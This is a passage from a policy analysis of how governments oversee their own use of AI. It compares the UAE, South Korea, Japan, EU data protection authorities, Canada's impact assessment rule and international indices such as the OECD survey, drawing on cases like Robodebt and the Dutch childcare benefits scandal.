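The law itself, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), also needs further decisions before it can work. The cabinet was supposed to issue detailed regulations within six months, by March 2022, but had not done so by June 2026. Companies have six months to comply once the regulations are issued, so that period has not begun. The cabinet must separately decide which acts count as violations and what the penalties are.

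Suppose a private company in the UAE uses software to reject a job application. The law allows the applicant to object and ask for a person to review the decision. If the company refuses, she can complain to the Data Office. But the office has never worked properly, and the cabinet has not issued its list of penalties, so even a successful complaint would have little effect.

This law exempts government data and government bodies, so she could not use it if a ministry's AI agent rejected her application. Nor could the patients in the hospital triage example if the hospital belonged to the government. This exemption matters more than which office enforces the law, because the government is planning one of the world's fastest expansions of public-sector AI. Even a strong and independent Data Office would have no power over most of that expansion unless the cabinet or another law gave it one.

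The June announcement transferred the Data Office's functions to the new Authority, so one body is now responsible for both data protection and building and promoting government AI. The announcement mentioned compliance by federal bodies, but not investigations of companies or complaints from the public. Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* notes that much depends on whether the Authority's formal mandate includes enforcement powers. The published functions do not make this clear.

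The Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, two financial free zones with their own laws, show that data protection can work in the United Arab Emirates. Each has a data protection commissioner. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that both commissioners issue decisions and impose sanctions, and suggests that the new Authority learn from them. A company in one of these zones therefore faces an active regulator, while a competitor elsewhere in the same city may not.

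#### Early signs of oversight

بيومي (2026), in *لحماية البيانات.. لجنة برلمانية توصي بإطار وطني موحد للحوكمة الرقمية*, reports that in August 2026 a parliamentary committee found that the United Arab Emirates had no clear national framework for using AI in official statistics, a basic government function. The committee saw this as a possible danger to data security and recommended a single national framework for digital governance. By then, the government had already set targets for AI agents and begun large-scale training.

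In October the UAE government presented a "control tower" that will follow the decisions of its AI agents, according to Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Al Olama described the country's approach as a balance between using the technology and protecting people. A central monitoring system could reveal an agent that makes the same mistake in several ministries. It would be more convincing as oversight if people outside the government could see its records, or if its operators answered to someone other than those responsible for meeting the adoption target.

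### Does promotion crowd out oversight?

| | South Korea | Japan | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads AI policy | President, through a committee | Prime minister, with all cabinet ministers | Cabinet, through the AI and Data Authority |
| General AI law | In force; fines suspended for at least a year | In force; contains no fines | None |
| Who enforces data protection | A separate commission | A separate commission | The Data Office on paper, now merging into the Authority; separate commissioners in two free zones |
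| Power over ministries' use of personal data | Can investigate and fine | Can inspect and recommend | Federal data protection law exempts government bodies |

Supporters of central leadership expect faster decisions, and these governments have often delivered them. South Korea and Japan each produced a national plan within months, while the Dutch cabinet needed 17 months just to choose its AI supervisors. A leader can also redirect spending, as when Lee's government proposed about 10 trillion won for AI in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. Services may improve too. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that a Korean AI system for drafting purchasing documents cut preparation time by 70 per cent. It also lists South Korea among the consistently high performers in its index of governments' readiness to use AI. The index is based on governments' own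 answers and gives credit for having oversight bodies, so a high score does not prove that those bodies catch mistakes.

It is harder to verify whether central leadership settles disputes. A president can decide which of two ministries will run a programme, and officials who expect that may agree sooner. But such discussions are mostly private, and neither the number of meetings nor a finished plan shows whether anyone gave way. Central leadership also does not help if ministers share a mistaken view, as when an Australian cabinet committee approved Robodebt.

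South Korea and the UAE have moved faster on promoting AI than on regulating it, which supports the critics. South Korea finished its plan to become a leading AI power while it suspended fines. The UAE assigned ministries their roles in introducing AI agents, but left its data protection law without regulations for more than four years. When the same leaders control both tasks, promotion tends to come first because it brings growth and publicity. Japan fits the pattern less well, because its parliament openly chose a law without fines. A government may reasonably decide that too little use of AI is a bigger problem than too little regulation.

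The Emirati case also complicates the argument, because the merger cannot have caused the Data Office's failure. The office failed while it was still legally separate from the AI office. Even an independent regulator needs staff and regulations to protect people. Morgan Lewis thinks the merger has finally created the conditions for enforcement, but the firm also asks whether AI and digital government will push data protection aside in the Authority's early phase. A small country may have good reasons to keep its few AI specialists in one place, so that the people who write the standards understand the systems.

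The Emirati Authority could keep its data protection specialists in a separate unit that does not answer to the managers of its AI work. Germany tried to solve a similar problem by putting oversight of police AI in a chamber whose members may not take instructions. The Emirati unit could have the same protection, a head whom the AI minister could not dismiss, and a duty to publish its decisions. The cabinet would also have to issue the missing regulations and extend the data protection law to government bodies. Otherwise, even a fully independent unit could not examine the AI that the rest of the Authority builds.

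## What the cases and surveys show about which arrangements work

Countries organise AI oversight so differently that their institutions are hard to compare directly. It is easier to ask the same four questions about particular systems.

| Case | Who could see it | Who could stop it | Who was independent | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | Tax officials; the ombudsman, for one group of families | Ministers, parliament and the courts; the data protection authority, for misuse of data | Ombudsman, data protection authority, courts | Tens of thousands of parents wrongly pursued, later compensation |
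| Netherlands, SyRI | The agencies using it; judges never saw the risk model | Ministers, the courts | Courts | Ended after almost six years |
| Australia, Robodebt | Two departments; the ombudsman, in part | Ministers, the courts | Ombudsman, tribunal, courts | $746 million refunded; the scheme lost money |
| United States, agencies' own AI | Agency boards and chief AI officers; the public, through lists | The agency, the budget office | Courts; inspectors general, in part | 3,611 uses listed, but no figure for systems stopped |
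| United Kingdom, West Midlands police tools | Ethics committee, for tools the police presented | Chief constable | Outside members of the committee | One model shelved, data removed from another |
| Germany, Ireland and Spain, high-risk AI | Regulators with rights to documents | The same regulators, once all their powers apply | Varies; strongest for data protection authorities | Main duties start in December 2027 |
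| South Korea, DeepSeek | Data protection commission, by questioning the company | The commission; ministries, on their own computers | The commission | Downloads paused, data practices changed |
| Japan, errors in benefit payments (not AI) | Digital Agency; later the data protection commission | The agency and ministers | The commission | Formal guidance to the agency |
| United Arab Emirates, government AI agents | AI and Data Authority | The Authority, the cabinet | No federal regulator with power over government data | Targets and training numbers |

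In the Dutch childcare case and in Robodebt, officials knew about the problem years before anyone ended it. The officials who understood the system worked for the agency that owned it, and the ombudsmen could only make recommendations. Courts were independent and could give orders, but only after someone had sued.

The West Midlands ethics committee and the South Korean commission both got a system changed, although the committee had no legal power and the commission could impose large fines. Both examined a specific system and questioned the people responsible for it. Those people had reasons to cooperate, since the police force had helped to create the committee and DeepSeek wanted its app back in the stores.

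These cases provide little evidence on whether a country needs one AI regulator or many, a question parliaments often debate. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare model began before either country had assigned anyone to supervise AI, and the European authorities cannot yet enforce the rules for most high-risk uses. The most detailed evidence comes from the failures, because inquiries and lawsuits forced governments to disclose it.

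### More bodies than checks

International surveys cover many more countries in much less depth. For its *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, the OECD asked governments what they had set up to oversee their own use of AI, and 36 member countries answered. Germany and the United States did not take part. The answers describe 2023 and 2024, so they miss almost everything governments have done under the EU AI Act.

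| What governments reported | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| An oversight body or ethics advisory body for AI in government | 30 |
| Both kinds of body | 15 |
| Risk assessment before use | 14 |
| Internal review committees | 12 |
| Audits of systems in use | 11 |
| Studies of the impact of particular AI uses | 10 |
| A public algorithm register | 6 |

The gap is wider than it appears from these totals. In the OECD's country tables, 13 of the 30 countries with an oversight or advisory body reported no risk assessments, review committees or audits. The 13 include Austria and Denmark, which each have both an oversight body and an advisory body. Two of the six countries without either body, Latvia and Mexico, reported one of the three checks. Countries with a body reported a check more often (17 of 30, against two of six), but six countries without a body are too few to establish a connection.

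Most of the bodies give advice. Of the 30 countries with such a body, 27 said it writes procedural guidance, such as codes of conduct. Only 16 countries reported that a public body enforces rules on government AI. Spain reported a body for ethical advice but none for regulatory oversight, although it had already founded AESIA, which cannot yet impose penalties.

The OECD writes that 14 countries "require" risk assessments, but the heading in its country table is "tools and/or requirements", so a government that only offers its staff a form might count. Its figure of ten countries for impact studies covers studies of a single AI use, and the country table lists only nine. Twenty countries reported an impact study if those on a whole sector, the whole government or society are included. Half of the governments said they based their decision to adopt AI on evidence of possible savings or efficiency.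 Australia had forecasts of that kind for Robodebt, and they were wrong.

The survey also relies on governments' own answers, which in one case can be compared with an independent audit of the same period. The Dutch government reported having risk assessments, review committees and audits, but the 2024 audit found no risk assessment for more than half of the AI systems in use. Both can be true, because a government can have a procedure that many of its offices skip. The survey can therefore show that a check exists somewhere in a government, but not how often officials carry it out.

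The same caution applies to registers. According to the OECD, the Dutch register had more than 1,300 entries and the British one 131. These totals do not reliably show which government uses more algorithms, or by how much, because the two have different rules on who must register and neither total includes systems that officials did not register.

Only eight countries had a way for citizens to complain or give feedback about government AI, though in both the Dutch childcare case and Robodebt, the people who received the demands for money were among the first to know that something was wrong.

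### How a committee becomes a score

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of the most advanced AI. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published it in November 2026. Unlike the OECD's survey, it includes Germany, the United States, China and India. Universities and safety organisations contributed, as did companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI. The assessors published no overall scores and asked readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

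The assessors used laws, official websites and other public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it had a national AI strategy. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave each indicator one of five grades, from S at the top to D. They treated grades of S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements".

| Area | Share of grades that were S or A |
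|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability, including for AI agents and supply chains | 27% |

Only six of the 24 countries had an S or A for reporting incidents and near misses. Results were uneven even in the strongest area, institutions. Sixteen countries had a high grade for setting standards, but only seven had one for their resources for governing AI and for their control of the government's own use of it. The indicator covering government use is the closest to the subject of the Dutch and Australian failures.

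The OECD and the World Internet Conference found a similar pattern in different groups of countries, which makes it more believable that governments create institutions faster than checks. But part of the pattern may come from the evidence, because governments usually announce new committees, while internal audits may leave no public trace. The World Internet Conference's assessors recorded a "no" when they could not find evidence, so a country that publishes little will look less prepared than it is.

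#### What earns a high grade

The grade for coordination and regulation shows the main weakness of such indices. A country gets an A if it has all of the following:

- a national coordinating body or lead department for AI;
- a regulator with legal powers over AI;
- a published record of the coordinating body's work since 2024, or some guidance, a report or an enforcement decision from the regulator.

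Suppose two countries meet these conditions. One country's regulator has found and corrected 50 faulty systems, and the other's has published one guide that nobody follows. Both countries get an A. If the first country meets every condition for an S except having an AI safety institute, founding one would raise its grade to an S, but correcting another 50 systems would not.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh tried to credit action as well as rules. To get an A or S for control over the deployment of AI, a country needs at least one real case in which an authority suspended, withdrew or restricted a system. Only five countries received one of those grades. The top grade for governing the state's own use of AI requires evidence that agencies acted on the recommendations of an audit or oversight body. These are better tests than counting committees, but a single suspension is enough to meet the deployment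 requirement, even if the authority chose the wrong system or missed many others.

The OECD's index of governments' AI maturity has a further problem as a measure of oversight, because governments also gain points for using AI in more areas of their work. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare the full set of official rules and programmes in the EU and seven countries, including whether the responsible institutions have the means to carry them out. They state that they evaluate policy on paper and do not estimate whether enforcement succeeds.

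In early 2017, at the height of Robodebt, Australia had an ombudsman, a privacy regulator, a benefits tribunal, a national audit office and a written protocol for exchanging tax data. An index that counted such institutions would have rated the country highly, so the case is a useful test for any index of this kind.

Indices are still useful for finding gaps. For example, a country with nowhere to report an AI incident has an obvious problem, even without a study of outcomes. But indices are misleading when governments treat a high score as evidence that their institutions protect people.

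### What data protection authorities can afford to do

Data protection authorities provide the best evidence of what happens after a government creates an oversight body, because they have existed for decades. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 of their leaders and staff in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023.

FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) describes authorities with strong legal powers and too few staff. In 2023, 20 authorities considered their funding insufficient and 23 considered themselves understaffed. Interviewees from only six countries thought their authority had enough staff for its compulsory tasks. Interviewees from almost ten countries mentioned a shortage of technology specialists, and one authority had only two. Several interviewees said that specialists left for better-paid private-sector jobs once the authority had trained them.

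FRA did not check what the interviewees said, and people who work for a public body often want it to have a larger budget. But the interviews contain some evidence that the complaints about resources had other causes too. At two authorities, legal officers said they could not begin certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers, who would normally be the ones asking for more money, said resources were sufficient.

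#### Complaints come first

Because of the shortage, many authorities have little time for investigations that they start themselves. EU law requires them to deal with every complaint, including trivial ones, so they put complaints first. This seriously weakens AI oversight where people, like the patients in the hospital triage example, do not know that software has assessed them and are therefore unlikely to complain.

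Ministries can add to the problem through their control of budgets, even if they never interfere in individual cases. According to FRA, data protection authorities in most EU countries submit their budget requests to the justice ministry or another ministry for approval. In one country, the ministry that approves the budget also runs large databases of sensitive personal data that the authority is supposed to supervise. Two authorities waited about two years for their annual budget. Most interviewees still believed that their authority acted independently of government. But FRA warns that a lack of resources can limit independence, because an authority without spare staff cannot investigate public bodies on its own initiative.

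All but one data protection authority reported a budget increase, and in 13 countries the increase was more than 50 per cent, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis's (2024) summary of the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Authorities can still have the shortages that FRA found, because their work has grown too. One interviewee reported an 80 per cent rise in complaints over two years. If an authority's budget grew by 50 per cent over the same period, it would have about 17 per cent less money for each complaint (1.5 ÷ 1.8 = 0.83).

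Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies in Europe, grew from 213 staff in early 2024 to 251 (Euronews, 2025). It received 11,091 new cases in its reporting year and resolved 10,510, so even with more staff it ended the year with 581 more open cases than it had at the start.

AI is now adding to the number of complaints. MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* reports that many European authorities received a record number in 2025. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints that year, almost five times as many as the year before, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The supervisor linked the rise to AI tools. Most of the complaints were inadmissible, and many concerned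 companies or national authorities, but staff still have to read them. People were probably using chatbots to write complaints and sending them to the wrong office.

Fines are a poor measure of what authorities can do. European authorities imposed about €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), but Ireland imposed 46 per cent of that, almost all in one decision against TikTok. An authority can also prevent more harm by making a benefits office correct a faulty model than by fining the office, but the correction would not count towards the total.

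Cooperation between the authorities also needs staff. In 2025, 47 people worked for their joint board, the EDPB, and organised more than 500 meetings. The board's budget that year was about €8.8 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The head of the secretariat, Isabelle Vereecken, said that staffing no longer matched its needs, although the board had secured an increase for 2026.

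These figures weaken the case for assigning AI oversight to data protection authorities without increasing their budgets. Their independence and experience are advantages, but an authority with a backlog may postpone its AI work too. The Dutch authority, for example, expects its budget to fall in 2027 while the government prepares to give it most of the country's sensitive AI cases.

### Canada's rule without a new regulator

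Canada chose a cheaper design for its federal government. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, introduced in 2019, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. Departments must publish the results. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that manages spending and administration, is responsible for the rule. The rule applies to automated decisions in general, so it can cover a simple formula as well as machine learning.

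The assessment is a questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and how easily the department could reverse a mistake. Officials' answers produce an impact score, which places the system in one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

Officials also answer questions about the precautions they have taken. If they earn at least 80 per cent of the available points for these, the impact score falls by 15 per cent. Suppose a benefits system has an impact score of 55 per cent of the maximum, which puts it in the third level. If the department scores well on precautions, the result becomes

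55% × 0.85 = 46.75%

The system drops to the second level, which covers scores from 26 to 50 per cent, and the software may now make the final decision without a person. Rewarding a department for consulting experts or testing its data is reasonable, but the same department answers both sets of questions, so an official who exaggerates the precautions can remove an important safeguard.

Canada's main protection against false answers is that it publishes the answers, so a lawyer or journalist can compare them with what happens to applicants. Australia offers less, because its central register of AI uses is internal. But Canada told the OECD that it had no auditing processes or internal review committees for government AI, so a false answer may stay in the record until someone outside government recognises it.

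Evidence on compliance is thin. The OECD describes the assessment as mandatory but gives no compliance rate, and Canada reported no studies of the impact of its AI. The published assessments are evidence that some departments follow the rule, but they don't show how many systems went into use without an assessment. Among the countries surveyed, only Canada, Australia and Estonia require agencies to record their AI uses in a central repository. An auditor could compare Canada's repository with the published assessments, determine which of the missing assessments the directive required, and interview those departments. The Dutch auditors did something similar with their country's register.

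Canada's design was quick to set up because the Treasury Board already had authority over departments. The government did not have to found an agency, recruit its leaders and wait for a law on penalties, as Spain did. But the rule does not cover private companies, and the Treasury Board consists of ministers, who may want a system to continue. The American arrangement is similar in this respect.

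### Five possible explanations

Governments and their critics usually attribute the quality of oversight to legal power, independence, money, access to information or political backing. The cases partly support each explanation, but each has at least one important exception.

Legal power mattered when an owner wanted to keep a system. The Dutch and Australian governments ignored earlier warnings from an ombudsman or legal adviser, and gave way only after a court had ruled against them or was about to. But the highest Dutch court for benefits cases could have softened the recovery rule throughout the years it upheld it. The West Midlands committee had no legal power, yet it persuaded the police to change two models.

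The record on independence is similarly mixed. The Dutch and Australian national ombudsmen were both independent of the agencies they investigated. Even so, the Dutch tax administration did not follow the ombudsman's advice, and the Australian ombudsman left the most important doubt out of the report.

Lack of money is the explanation with the best evidence across countries, because FRA found the same shortages in so many of them. It explains why an authority might never open a case, but much less about what happens when someone has already found the fault. The Australian ombudsman's staff had the 2014 legal advice before they published, so a larger budget would not have helped them find it. The West Midlands committee had no budget of its own.

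Overseers seem to need access to information to find a technical error, such as the different error rates in the triage example. But the judges in the SyRI case never saw the risk model, and they counted its secrecy against the government. A legal rule that treats secrecy this way may protect people even when an overseer cannot get the documents, and it gives governments a reason to disclose them.

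Most of the cases are consistent with the idea that oversight works when it has political backing. Ministers defended Robodebt and the strict Dutch recovery rules for years, and both lasted. The West Midlands force wanted advice, and no Korean ministry stood to lose from action against DeepSeek. SyRI is an exception because it ended even though the government had defended it in court. Political backing is also the easiest explanation to fit to a case afterwards, because people may infer from an overseer's success or failure whether it had support. A fair test would need a measure of support from before the result was known, such as a minister's written promise to follow the overseer's advice.

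### Why the evidence cannot separate them

There are too few cases to tell the possible explanations apart. If each of the five factors is either present or absent, they can combine in 32 ways. The table at the start of this section has nine rows, and the results for several are not yet known.

The factors also tend to occur together. A typical data protection authority gets its legal powers, formal independence and right to documents from the same law. If it stops a harmful system, nobody can tell which of these was responsible. Similarly, FRA noticed that newer authorities and those in smaller countries were generally shorter of money, staff and technology all at once.

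Governments understandably change many things after a scandal, which makes it harder to tell which changes worked. Australia has changed its budget rules, its tribunal and its AI policy since the Robodebt inquiry. If the country avoids another such scheme, supporters of each reform will credit that reform, but the real reason may be that ministers remember Robodebt.

Failures are also much easier to study than successes. A disaster produces a public inquiry with thousands of documents, but if an official drops a bad idea because a regulator would object, there may be no record. Researchers had to interview the police lab's staff to learn that the West Midlands committee influenced projects before it saw them.

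The number of known errors is a poor measure of how well oversight works, because good oversight finds more errors. Suppose regulators in one country find 40 of its 100 faulty systems, while regulators in another find five of 200. The second country will report one-eighth as many faults but leave 195 faulty systems in use, compared with 60 in the first. The Dutch figures on missing risk assessments look bad partly because the Netherlands has auditors who looked for them. A country without such auditors, or without a free press, could appear to have no problem.

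To measure oversight properly, researchers would have to estimate how many faults exist as well as how many the authorities find. Independent specialists could test a random sample of government systems and then check which faults the responsible bodies already knew about. They would need to use the same tests in places with different oversight arrangements, preferably before and after a change in those arrangements.

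Germany's 16 states may offer a useful comparison. Some could have their data protection authority supervise the state government's AI while others create a new office, all under the same federal law and EU rules. If auditors tested similar AI systems used for tax or schools in each state, they could learn whether one type of authority found more of the faults, and whether the offices using the systems then corrected them. The comparison would be imperfect because the states differ in wealth and politics.
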